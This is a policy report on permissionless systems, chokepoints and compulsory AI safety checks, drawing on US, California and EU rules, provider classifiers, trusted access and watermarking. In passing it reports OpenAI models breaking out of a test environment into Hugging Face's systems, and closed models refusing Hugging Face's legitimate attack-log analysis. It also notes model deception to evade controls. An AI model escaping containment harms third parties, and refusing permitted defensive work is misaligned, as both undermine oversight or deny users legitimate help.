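# Permissionless systems and compulsory AI safety layers: the risk of control by a single company

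## What do "permissionless", "safety layer" and "chokepoint" mean?

A permissionless system is one that anyone can use, build on or run without approval from an owner or gatekeeper. The web is a well-known example, because nobody has to approve a page before it goes online. Public blockchains, the shared ledgers behind Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies, are also permissionless. Open-weight AI models are too, because anyone can download, run and modify their trained parameters (the "weights"). A safety layer is a check that stands between people and a capability and can allow, refuse, flag or record what they do. Spam filters and bank identity checks are examples.

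Some AI risks look serious enough that AI companies, legislators and campaigners want safety layers that nobody can skip. But whoever operates such a layer has power over everyone who must use it, and the operator may turn out to be a single company. The layer is then a chokepoint, meaning that users cannot avoid or replace it and its operator can decide who gets through. By contrast, each user or developer can choose whether to adopt an opt-in layer and can later leave it.

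### Six places for a check

Suppose a developer downloads an open-weight model from a public site and wraps it in software that lets it pursue a goal by taking actions, which makes it an agent. The developer also gives the agent a wallet, the program that holds the secret keys for spending cryptocurrency. The agent then buys data and computing time, paying on a public blockchain. Nobody has approved any of this, but somebody could add a check at six places.

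| Place | What a check there could do | What it means for this developer |
|---|---|---|
| Release of the model | The company that trained the model, or an outside evaluator, tests it before the company decides whether to publish the weights | The check is over before the developer arrives, and nobody can call back copies that people already have |
| Provider's interface | A company that runs a model on its own servers screens each request with a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks what it judges dangerous | The developer runs a private copy and sends no requests there |
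| Download site | The site's operator asks for identification or takes the file down | Another site, or a friend's copy, will do |
| Wallet or agent software | The software's maker blocks payments to listed addresses, or makes the agent wait for a person's approval | The developer picked this software and can change it |
| Blockchain network | The operators of the computers that keep the ledger leave out certain payments | One operator's refusal matters little while others accept the payment |
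| Chip | The processor runs only approved software, or supplies an attestation, a cryptographic proof of the condition that hardware or software is in | This is the hardest check to escape, since few companies design such chips |

"Permissionless" therefore describes a single step better than a whole product. The developer can pay on the blockchain without anyone's approval but still depends on a chip company for the underlying hardware.

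Even at the network step, a permissionless system has rules. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (Yaga, Mell and colleagues, 2018), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines a blockchain network as permissionless if anyone can read and write to it without authorisation. A permissioned network admits only particular people or organisations. Bitcoin users can open an account without the identification that banking laws usually require, but every payment carries a digital signature, and computers across the network check that each payment is valid, so a forged one fails. The design has no central authority that could refuse a valid payment because of who sent it.

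Whether a developer wants a check also depends on whom it protects. The developer will probably want a spending limit in the wallet, which protects them from the agent's mistakes, but may prefer to switch off a block on payments for stolen data, which protects other people from the developer.

### Where the permissionless idea came from

The idea's technical origin is *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984), a paper about where in a computer network a designer should put functions such as error correction and encryption. Its main example is a program that copies a file from computer A to computer B. The data can be corrupted on A's disk, by the software, in either processor or in transit, and either computer can crash partway through. A network that guarantees perfect transmission prevents only the errors in transit, so the program at B still has to read the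 finished file back from its own disk, compute a checksum (a short number derived from the contents) and send it to A for comparison. With that check in place, a more reliable network reduces the number of retries but doesn't affect whether the final copy is correct.

A network at MIT applied a checksum to data on each hop between gateways, so programmers there assumed that transmission was reliable. But one gateway had a fault that swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes while it copied data internally, where the checksum gave no protection. The fault damaged source files of an operating system, and their owners had to compare them by hand with old listings.

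Saltzer and colleagues concluded that a function that only the end points can perform completely does not belong in the middle, except to improve performance. They added that putting the function in a shared lower layer burdens applications that do not need it, and that this layer often has too little information to do the job well. They also cited the computer scientist Butler Lampson, who wanted applications to be able to replace any lower-layer function with their own version.

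"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" presents this engineering advice as a guideline, not an absolute rule. It also allows an exception that is directly relevant to safety layers, since a network may need to encrypt all traffic itself to stop a misbehaving user or program from leaking information. The end-to-end argument works for file copying because the person copying the file wants an intact copy. It gives much less support to leaving a check at the end point when the person there is the danger.

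Legal scholars later turned the guideline into a political ideal of an internet with no filtering in the middle. Zittrain (2006) argued in *The Generative Internet* that they should instead protect "generativity", a technology's capacity to produce "unprompted change driven by large, varied, and uncoordinated audiences". Generativity depends on how much effort the technology saves, how many tasks it suits, how easily people master it and how readily they can get it. Microsoft Windows counted as generative, although its code was closed, because outsiders could write and distribute programs for it without an arrangement with Microsoft.

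Zittrain pointed out that an unfiltered network leaves people free only if they control their own machines. Most people could not defend a personal computer against viruses, so if the network did not protect them, they would buy locked-down machines whose manufacturers chose which programs could run. Zittrain was therefore willing to let internet providers screen out viruses if that kept computers open, and proposed a general rule that changes should be made where they do least harm to generativity. The rule gives little help in telling a good concession from a bad one. Zittrain also warned that without public-interest bodies to assess software, the job would fall to a few private firms with "incentives to become gatekeepers for purposes other than security".

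The phrase "permissionless innovation" is narrower and refers to permission from public officials. In *Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer (2014) argued that inventors should not need such permission before they develop and deploy something new. Experiments should be legal by default unless someone makes a compelling case that they will bring serious harm. Thierer rejected the precautionary principle, which puts the burden of proof on inventors to show that their inventions are harmless.

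The internet is Thierer's main evidence, and it did not start out permissionless. Commercial use was not allowed until 1989. A 1982 MIT handbook warned students that it was illegal to send email for profit or for political purposes over the ARPANET, the internet's predecessor. Online commerce, search engines and social networks appeared after the restrictions ended. The internet is a good example of what a permission rule can prevent, but it also favours his argument, since a failed website harms few people.

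Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, apply that point to AI. They share much of Thierer's distrust of early regulation, but argue that a truly transformative technology with military uses will need at least some rules, as nuclear weapons did. Thierer's definition allows such rules because it makes an exception for serious harm. According to Technology Liberation Front's *Does permissionless innovation even mean anything* (2017), a blog post that repeats the definition, people who use the phrase "permissionless innovation" rarely call for abolishing any law or agency, and mostly mean "don't rush to regulate".

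Thierer's question doesn't cover private companies. If a wallet company blocked the developer's payments, the developer would still need permission, even though no public official had refused it. Zittrain's worry covers that case, and so does the definition of "permissionless" at the start of this section.

### Testing for a chokepoint

*Weaponised interdependence*, by the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019), gave "chokepoint" its current meaning in the study of networks. It examines hubs in the world economy, such as SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use for international payments. States with authority over a hub can limit or penalise others' use of it, which Farrell and Newman call the "chokepoint effect". This works because hubs are very efficient to use and very hard to bypass. These states can also read the information that passes through the hub, which is the "panopticon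 effect". A safety layer that keeps records gives its operator this second power even if it never refuses anyone.

Their subject is states. The reasoning carries over to a company that runs a hub, with the reservation that the company itself answers to a government. It suggests three questions to ask of any check:

1. **Can users go round it?** The developer with a private copy of a model goes round every provider's classifier. Somebody who needs a model that exists only on one company's servers cannot, so the answer depends on the user.
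2. **Can they replace it?** A higher price does not settle this. In a discussion that the Japan Economic Foundation published, the speaker considers what would happen if Australia refused to sell coal to China. Chinese firms would pay more and buy elsewhere, so China would not really be cut off. Sometimes a replacement exists but is useless to anyone who moves alone. Facebook's rivals have this problem, Farrell and Newman note, because a user who leaves needs to know that everyone else is leaving too.
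3. **Does its operator have discretion?** Nobody can pay on Bitcoin without a valid signature, but the signature check follows a fixed rule, and no operator can waive it for friends or tighten it for enemies.

A check is a chokepoint if the answers are no, no and yes.

Dollar clearing, the system through which banks settle payments in dollars, passes the test. A bank that loses access to it "is no longer a global bank", as the same speaker put it, and no other supplier is plausible. The US government bases its financial sanctions on this and chooses whom to bar.

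A blocklist in the developer's wallet is not a chokepoint. Its maker has complete discretion over the list, but the developer can install another wallet or write a program that signs payments directly, and the network will accept them. The blocklist could become a chokepoint, even if the wallet stayed the same, if every shop and exchange that the agent deals with began to accept payments only from wallets with that blocklist.

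### Who holds which power

Control of a check involves four powers that different people can hold, so "Who controls the check?" often needs more than one answer. In dollar clearing, for example, a government has the discretion, while other organisations process the payments.

Suppose a legislature requires every wallet to block payments to criminals. The legislature writes the rule and wallet companies run the check, but another firm may compile the list of criminal addresses, and a court may hear complaints from people whose addresses are listed by mistake. If ten competing wallet companies all buy the same list, the firm that compiles it decides whom their users can pay. Similarly, if a chip runs only software signed with a particular key, whoever holds that key can stop any program from running on it. Every check produces false positives, which are harmless requests or users that it wrongly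 blocks, and those errors stand if nobody hears appeals.

Government and industry can also share these powers. An executive order of June 2026 set up a federal review of frontier models, those at or near the highest level of capability. According to Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026), the Treasury and other agencies design the framework with AI developers, and the National Security Agency assesses the models against classified criteria. Developers and the government jointly choose the "trusted partners" who get early access, but the order sets no criteria for that choice. The article describes no route of appeal.

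### Compulsory in law and compulsory in practice

A check is compulsory in law if a legal rule requires it. It is compulsory in practice if no legal rule requires it but anyone who refuses it loses the market, the network or the users. An example would be a blocklist that every shop insists on.

Governments often do play a part. Tusikov's doctoral dissertation, *Chokepoints*, examined eight agreements from 2010 to 2013 under which firms such as Google and PayPal acted against websites that sold counterfeit goods. The agreements were labelled "voluntary best practices", but Tusikov calls "voluntary" a deliberate misnomer because officials and rights holders had used varying degrees of coercion to get the firms to sign.

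The June 2026 order has led to the same dispute. Its most important clause, according to Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), states that nothing in the order authorises mandatory licensing of AI models. Within weeks, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the result a de facto licensing regime whose requirements nobody knew. Two events lay behind this charge. First, as the Center for American Progress recounts, the government used export controls to force Anthropic's model Fable out of public access. Export controls are binding law, but they are not the law that set up the review. Second, OpenAI apparently released GPT-5.6 to only a small set of US companies because the government had asked. A request creates no legal duty, so that restriction was at most compulsory in practice.

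A voluntary standard can also become compulsory in stages, for some organisations before others. In *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, Liu (2026) traces the cybersecurity framework that NIST published in 2014 as voluntary guidance. In 2016 the officials who oversee federal audits reorganised their measures to match it. In 2017 an executive order and a budget-office memo gave agencies 90 days to report how they were implementing it, and agencies that did badly risked cuts to their technology budgets. Government contractors had to follow it too. Ohio, Utah and other states then gave organisations a legal defence against data-breach lawsuits if their security programmes matched a recognised standard such as this one. The framework is generally still voluntary for private operators of critical infrastructure.

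## Which AI safety checks are compulsory today, and who runs them?

As of December 2026, no law requires everyone to go through an AI safety layer run by a single company. The closest equivalent is the safety classifier that a provider puts in front of its own models. Nobody can use the hosted models without going through it, and the provider holds all four powers over it. But it covers only that provider's models, and a user who dislikes it can often switch to another company.

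The table lists the main checks that exist now. It leaves out the bills before the US Congress, because none of them is law.

| Check | Who must pass it | Compulsory? | Who writes the rule | Who runs the check | Who keeps the list or key | Who hears appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's safety classifier | Users of that provider's hosted models | In practice | Provider | Provider | Provider | Provider, if anyone |
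| Trusted access, such as Project Glasswing | People who want a capability that the provider withholds from the public | In practice | Provider | Provider | Provider | Provider, if anyone |
| Federal review under the June order | Developers of frontier models | Not in law; disputed in practice | Treasury and other agencies, with developers | National Security Agency | Government and developers choose "trusted partners" together | No known route |
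| September accord | The six companies that signed | No | The companies and the White House | Company safety teams and the auditors they hire | Each company picks its own auditor | No known route |
| California's frontier AI law | Developers of the largest models | In law | State legislature | Developers, which publish safety plans and report incidents | No list or key | State courts |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Providers that offer models in the EU | In law | EU legislature | Providers test, and the European Commission supervises | Commission decides which models pose "systemic risk" | EU courts |
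| EU marking of AI-generated content | Providers of AI generators | In law | EU legislature | Providers | Usually whoever makes the mark | National authorities and courts |

### Providers' classifiers and trusted access

A classifier reads the user's request, and often the model's answer as the model writes it, and scores how dangerous the exchange looks. If the score passes a threshold the company has set, the exchange stops. In May 2025, Anthropic switched on these classifiers for its model Claude Opus 4 to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. No law required this, but Anthropic had promised in its own safety policy to add such protections once it could no longer rule out that a model would give real help to someone building one of these weapons.

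Computer security is a harder case because attackers and defenders ask for the same things. Someone who wants working code to exploit a software flaw may be planning a break-in or testing their own company's systems. The classifier has only the text to judge by, so loosening a strict threshold that frustrates defenders also helps attackers.

The companies address this with trusted access, which keeps the strict setting for the public and relaxes it for people the provider has vetted. Applicants state who they are and why they want the capability, and the provider checks this information. Approved accounts then get fewer refusals or access to a model that other accounts can't use. The provider can keep monitoring an account and can withdraw its approval. OpenAI introduced its version, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Individuals verify their identity, while businesses can apply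 for a whole team.

Project Glasswing, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was much more selective. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, and the company decided not to offer the model to the public. It gave access to launch partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and to about 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. This was meant to let them repair the flaws before models of similar ability became common.

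That is a sensible reason to stagger a release. Staggering it also gave Anthropic discretion over which security firms could work with the model. A rival of CrowdStrike outside the group could not get around the restriction, because the model existed only on servers that Anthropic or its partners controlled. It also could not find a replacement unless another available model was as good at finding flaws. Those are the three marks of a chokepoint, although this one covered a single capability and would last only until somebody else offered the same thing.

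### The June order and the September accord

The federal review of frontier models is based on Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order lets developers give the government early access to a new model for up to 30 days. Roll Call described the reviews as voluntary, and the Federation of American Scientists effectively did too in *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026). One of the federation's projects is to strengthen the order with independent assessment and published criteria for trusted partners.

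A developer can legally decline the review, but it is less clear whether it could then release its model. The government has other means of stopping a release, as it showed with the export controls that led to the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *The strongest AI bills yet*, an issue of the newsletter Transformer (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), treats the administration's current approach as a de facto licensing system. That may be right, but the public evidence is thin. One suspension and one request that OpenAI apparently went along with show that officials can hold a model back, but not that they would do so whenever a developer skipped the review.

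The accord of 29 September is voluntary, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Trump and the heads of AI companies signed it at the White House, and it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The Straits Times article adds that the accord includes protections against AI gaining access to systems it should not, and that Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. "Super intelligence" in the accord's name is the administration's term for AI, which Trump has told agencies to use.

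The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Basu summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. So far the accord isn't compulsory in practice either, since Microsoft and Amazon haven't signed it and still sell AI.

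At first the accord had no dates. The White House task force on AI, which the government calls the Super Intelligence (SI) Force, adopted its charter in October, as Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. On 3 December the White House published deadlines that the task force had agreed with the six companies, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets them out:

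- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It is also to "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

These pledges are still voluntary. Stan notes that they set no date by which the auditors must finish, so a company could meet the first deadline by signing a contract on December 31. The more basic weakness is that the company writes the standards and hires the auditor who checks them. The auditor has a reason to be lenient if it depends on the company for its next contract.

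Campaigners had objected to this kind of arrangement before the accord existed. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, the Future of Life Institute and other groups wrote to Senate leaders that the companies' commitments to transparency "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They asked for mandatory independent audits and for safety standards that the government sets and can enforce.

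Giving the job to a public body does not guarantee independence, however. The Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is meant to be an independent division, but its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). If a centre like this ever decides which models may go on sale, it will matter a great deal whether its staff answer to scientists, the commerce secretary or the president's advisers.

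### What state law already requires

The binding American rules on frontier models come from the states. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reviews these laws in the context of federal opposition to state regulation. It also notes that OpenAI openly argued for licensing powerful models in 2023.

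California's law applies to developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency office. The law requires these disclosures but doesn't require anyone to approve a model before release, so a developer that has published its plan and reports can release the model the same day.

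The definition of an incident determines how much officials learn. According to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the state laws with a June 2026 federal draft, the state definitions generally require actual harm, such as injury or loss of property, but they also count cases in which a model uses deception to evade its developer's controls.

Roll Call reported that that federal draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. In September, Senate negotiators were still planning to override state AI laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would do this and also create a duty of care and a power to block releases. In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published her own principles, which Roll Call covered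 under the headline *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). By December, though, none of the three leading frontier bills would override stronger state laws.

### Three bills that could block a model

All three bills would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and a system for evaluating advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous models. They differ in when the government steps in and who does the testing. The table draws mainly on the comparison by Hashim and colleagues.

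| | FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Sen. Adam Schiff |
| Stage in early December 2026 | Revised version of a July bill | Discussion draft | Introduced on 3 December |
| Who could block a model | The federal government, through the Commerce Department | The Commerce Secretary | The federal government, through the Commerce Department |
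| Approval before every release? | No | No, but government tests come first and can lead to a block | Yes |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations |
| Effect on open-weight models | Size tests in the July version apply whether or not the weights are public | Tests come before deployment, while a block can still work | Developer needs approval before it publishes the weights |

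MONITOR is the clearest case of a compulsory check, because a developer would need approval before each release of an advanced model. Schiff's announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, describes it as "commonsense regulations" for the most advanced and most dangerous AI development.

Under SAFE, a model would have to meet government standards, and officials would test it before the company deployed it, even internally. The company could then release it unless the Commerce Secretary stopped it. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes the power to stop models as "targeted emergency authority" for a serious and immediate danger, with civil penalties for companies that break the rules. That sounds narrower than the general power to block a release that Hashim and colleagues describe.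 The office's statement accompanied an outline on 19 November, while the newsletter compares a later draft, so the bill may have expanded in between. It may also contain both powers.

SAFE would also apply earlier in AI development than any check in use today. Officials could limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities or how much it puts into developing them, and could require a set level of human oversight. They could in effect ban AI research that runs without people. The Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the measures would start 18 months after the bill passed, which would be July 2028 if Congress passed it in January 2027.

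FRONTIER prescribes the least and sets no binding federal safety standards. Trahan released a summary of the new version on 19 November and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. The July version gives a good idea of how the bill would work. *Congress moves at tech pace* explains that it divided developers into three classes by size. Anyone who trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations would have to file transparency reports and incident reports. A "large" developer, with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also have to register, publish a safety framework and pay for an independent audit every year. The top class was for "very large" developers.

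The July bill defined a catastrophic risk as one that could materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, lists the ways this could happen, starting with help in making or releasing chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The bill set a lower threshold for reporting than the state laws did. The theft of a model's weights would count as a critical safety incident even if nobody had yet been harmed.

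A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would write the rules. The *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), also from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, gives this official the job of licensing and overseeing the independent verification organisations. Licensing would fix one defect of the September accord, because a company could no longer hire any evaluator it liked. But it raises the question of how many organisations would be licensed, which SAFE avoids by using government staff. If the Under Secretary licensed a dozen capable organisations, a developer treated unfairly by one could try another. If there were only one or two, every large developer would depend on a private evaluator to meet its legal duties. Under MONITOR, which relies on similar organisations and requires approval before release, such an evaluator could delay a competitor's product by working slowly.

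Open-weight models fit awkwardly into all three bills. The comparison by Hashim and colleagues mentions no separate rules for them, and the size tests in the July FRONTIER Act depend on computing power and money, so giving a model away would not exempt a company. A government block would work on an open-weight model only before publication, because after that copies are in private hands. MONITOR's approval rule and SAFE's early testing both apply before publication, but an emergency order after release would work only briefly, if at all.

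### The European Union's powers

The EU's AI Act is the clearest example of a legal safety regime for AI models that already applies across a large market. It became law in 2024 and has placed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The European Commission has had the power to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026.

The Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to write technical documentation, give information to the businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold. A provider can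 argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can apply the label to models below the threshold.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, but it doesn't need the Commission's approval before a release. The Commission can act later if something looks wrong. It can demand documents and, if those are not enough, evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so, and ask for access to the source code. It can then ask the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which it can challenge in the EU's Court of Justice.

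The four powers are therefore more separate here than in any American arrangement. The legislature wrote the duties, companies do most of the testing, the Commission supervises, and a court can overrule the Commission. A provider can show that it complies by following a code of practice that independent experts drafted, or by some other means. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025 but remained bound by the Act.

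These rules still strengthen the companies' own classifiers. The Act requires a provider to reduce systemic risks but doesn't specify how, and a classifier is an obvious way to do so for a model on the provider's own servers. The provider can then tell users, with some truth, that the law requires it to screen them, while it alone sets the threshold and decides whom to exempt. This is as close as current law comes to making people go through a company's safety layer. It is far from requiring a single layer for everyone, because each provider may build its own or use a better method if it has one.

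The Act places fewer requirements on open-source models. A provider does not have to supply the technical documentation or the information for businesses if it publishes the model's weights, architecture and information on use, under a licence that lets people use, modify and share the model freely. A company that publishes weights but restricts who may use them does not qualify. Exempt providers still need the copyright policy and the training summary. The exemption does not apply to models that pose systemic risk.

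People who download a model mostly stay outside these duties. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model counts as its provider only if the change is large. The indicative threshold is a third of the computing power used to train the original. A developer who wraps an open-weight model in agent software, or gives it modest extra training, falls far below that. A recall order to the original provider would not affect that developer's copy either.

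### Who can read the marks on AI-generated content?

The AI Act also requires the makers of AI generators to mark generated images, sound, video and text as artificial in a machine-readable form. The duty has applied to new generators since 2 August 2026. Tools that only help with standard editing or don't substantially change the user's input are exempt. Open-source generators have no general exemption, so a developer who downloads an image model and turns it into a product for European customers has to mark the pictures.

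A mark is useful only to people who can detect it, and who controls detection depends on the technique. One method attaches a signed record to the file. The best-known format is Content Credentials, an open standard from a coalition whose members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Anyone can write software that reads these records, but the software needs a list of trusted signers, which gives some power to whoever keeps that list. The coalition keeps one, but developers can use a different one. The record is easy to lose, because a screenshot doesn't copy it and many websites remove it from uploaded files.

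A watermark lasts better because it is part of the content. A simple version for text uses a secret key to divide the possible next words into a favoured half and an unfavoured half at each step, and makes the model slightly more likely to choose favoured words. Readers don't notice the difference, and only someone with the key can count the favoured words. In 400 words of ordinary writing, about 200 will be favoured, give or take 10. A count of 240 is four standard deviations above the average and very unlikely to be chance.

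Whoever holds a watermark's key controls detection, and has good reason to keep it secret, because forgers could use a public key to put the mark on a genuine photograph or document, or to check whether they had removed it from a fake. For example, in 2024 Google published code for its SynthID text watermark, which lets other developers mark their own models' text with their own keys, but finding the mark in text from Google's Gemini models still requires Google's keys. When Google launched a detector in 2025, it admitted early testers first and put journalists and researchers on a waiting list. Later that year, it let users of its Gemini app ask whether an image carried the SynthID mark.

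Lawmakers have tried to give the public access to detectors without making companies hand over their keys. California's AI Transparency Act, which takes effect on 2 August 2026, requires large providers to offer the public a free tool that checks whether an image, video or sound recording came from their own systems. A December 2025 draft of the EU's voluntary code on marking asked providers for something similar. Under both approaches, each company controls the detector for its own content. A newspaper with a suspicious picture may therefore have to try one company's detector after another. Even if none of them finds anything, the picture could still come from an open-weight model whose user switched the watermark off.

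A single detector for all AI-generated content would be much more convenient, and the AI Act encourages this by requiring marks to be "interoperable" as far as is technically feasible. The industry could achieve it through an open standard or by adopting one company's watermark. Nvidia agreed in 2025 to put Google's SynthID watermark into videos from its Cosmos models, so SynthID is already used outside Google. If most other providers did the same, Google would hold the keys to the industry's main watermark, even though the law would still let each provider choose its own method.

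## Why make any safety check compulsory when capable models can be downloaded?

Someone who runs a downloaded model avoids nearly all of today's compulsory checks, and the best downloadable models are only months behind the best closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. Compulsory checks may therefore seem to inconvenience only honest people. Supporters of compulsion have a good reply, although it works better for some risks than for others.

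### The case for compulsion

The case for compulsory checks starts with the people harmed by risks they didn't choose. A user who runs an agent without a spending limit accepts that risk, but the victims of a cyberattack don't agree to be attacked. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. With $1,000 of computing power, it could build an attack on the Firefox browser that exposed a victim's files and saved passwords as soon as the victim loaded a web page. Most Firefox users have probably never heard of GLM-5.3, and they have no say in which safety layers the people who run it adopt.

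AI companies could protect third parties from attacks without any law, but a company that did so alone would bear the full cost. Suppose two companies sell equally good models and one adds a strict classifier. That company pays to run the classifier and loses some customers to its rival because the classifier blocks their harmless requests. The people spared an attack pay neither company anything. A rule that binds both companies removes the rival's advantage.

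There is little evidence that careful companies lose business. On 28 July 2026, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, describes their concern as intense competitive pressure combined with AI that speeds up AI research. The employees are well placed to observe that pressure, but they did not measure lost sales.

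Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* describes one concrete case. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models for download. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the logs of the attack, commercial closed models refused the work on security grounds, so it used open models on its own machines. The closed providers' caution lost them work from the victim of an attack.

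Companies could agree among themselves to be careful, but competition law may make this difficult. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, acknowledged in a September essay that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. He preferred regulation of all the American frontier companies because it also covers those "unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". The lawyer Preston Byrne quotes both remarks to attack them, and *Who Aligns the Aligners?* (Byrne, 2026) repeats a point from David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, that Anthropic is free to slow its own work. That is true, but other companies could continue at the same pace.

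Byrne's better objection is that American law generally protects writing software as a form of expression. This objection probably applies most strongly to rules on open weights, because publishing a file resembles publishing a book more than running an online service does.

Releasing a model's weights is also irreversible. A company that discovers a problem with a hosted model can tighten the classifier the same day, close an account or withdraw the model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that none of these measures works on copies that other people hold. People who download a model can also remove the safeguards that its developer trained into it. A test that wrongly delays a harmless model for a month deprives the public of it for that month, but the release of a dangerous model can't be undone. That is a reason to test models before publication.

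In August 2026, Z.ai warned that GLM-5.3 was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and it voluntarily held back the weights for two weeks of safety work. Only selected security partners could use the model in the meantime, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then released the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and share them. Two weeks of testing is better than none, but Z.ai chose the length of the delay and decided for itself when the model was ready, and nothing obliges it to wait next time.

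The people most worth stopping are those planning an attack, and they won't install a safety layer that refuses to help them, so opt-in layers aren't enough. They will also ignore a compulsory layer on their own computers. Compulsion helps only if it applies to someone the attacker depends on, such as the company that trains the model or, outside AI, the company that makes DNA to order.

The argument for compulsory checks therefore supports a test that developers must complete before they release a dangerous model, but gives little support to a check on every person who uses one. It also leaves open who should run the test, and a poor choice could give one company control.

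### What Anthropic, OpenAI and campaigners asked for

In July 2026 there were reports that US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Some people accused Anthropic, which sells closed models, of wanting a ban to protect its business. Amodei replied on 27 July in a statement from Anthropic that the company had never called for a ban on open-weight models and did not want one. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He also argued that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would not prevent attacks, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

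Amodei also asked for tighter controls on selling advanced chips to China and action against "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. In addition, Amodei wanted compulsory safety testing before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and alignment, which here means whether a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Amodei thought the tests should settle whether open models are more dangerous than closed ones, and welcomed industry proposals that would exempt less capable models entirely.

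The statement leaves out what should happen to a model that fails. The developer of a closed model could add a stricter classifier and try again, but this wouldn't be enough for an open model, because users could run it without the classifier. Unless the developer could make the open model itself safe, it would probably have to withhold the weights. A testing rule can therefore stop particular open models even though it bans no category of model, and much of the dispute is about how often that would happen.

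OpenAI also wants compulsory rules. Lehane (2026), who runs the company's global affairs, called on 9 September in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* for national requirements that depend on what a model can do, including common tests, independent assessment and incident reporting. They would apply to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" with the most capable systems and exempt startups and researchers far from the frontier. Lehane said frontier safety policy should not become "open-weights policy by another name". He also argued that public standards would reduce the concentration of power, because the frontier companies now largely write their own rules.

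That last argument is reasonable, but OpenAI would have an interest in how Congress wrote the standards. Stanciuc (2026) observes in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind.

ARI and the other signatories of September's letter to the Senate went further, arguing that companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety". They cited whistleblowers and a summer of incidents involving AI agents. They asked for outsiders to examine models before companies used them internally and again before public release, and for Congress to leave states free to pass stronger laws. The letter does not mention open-weight models.

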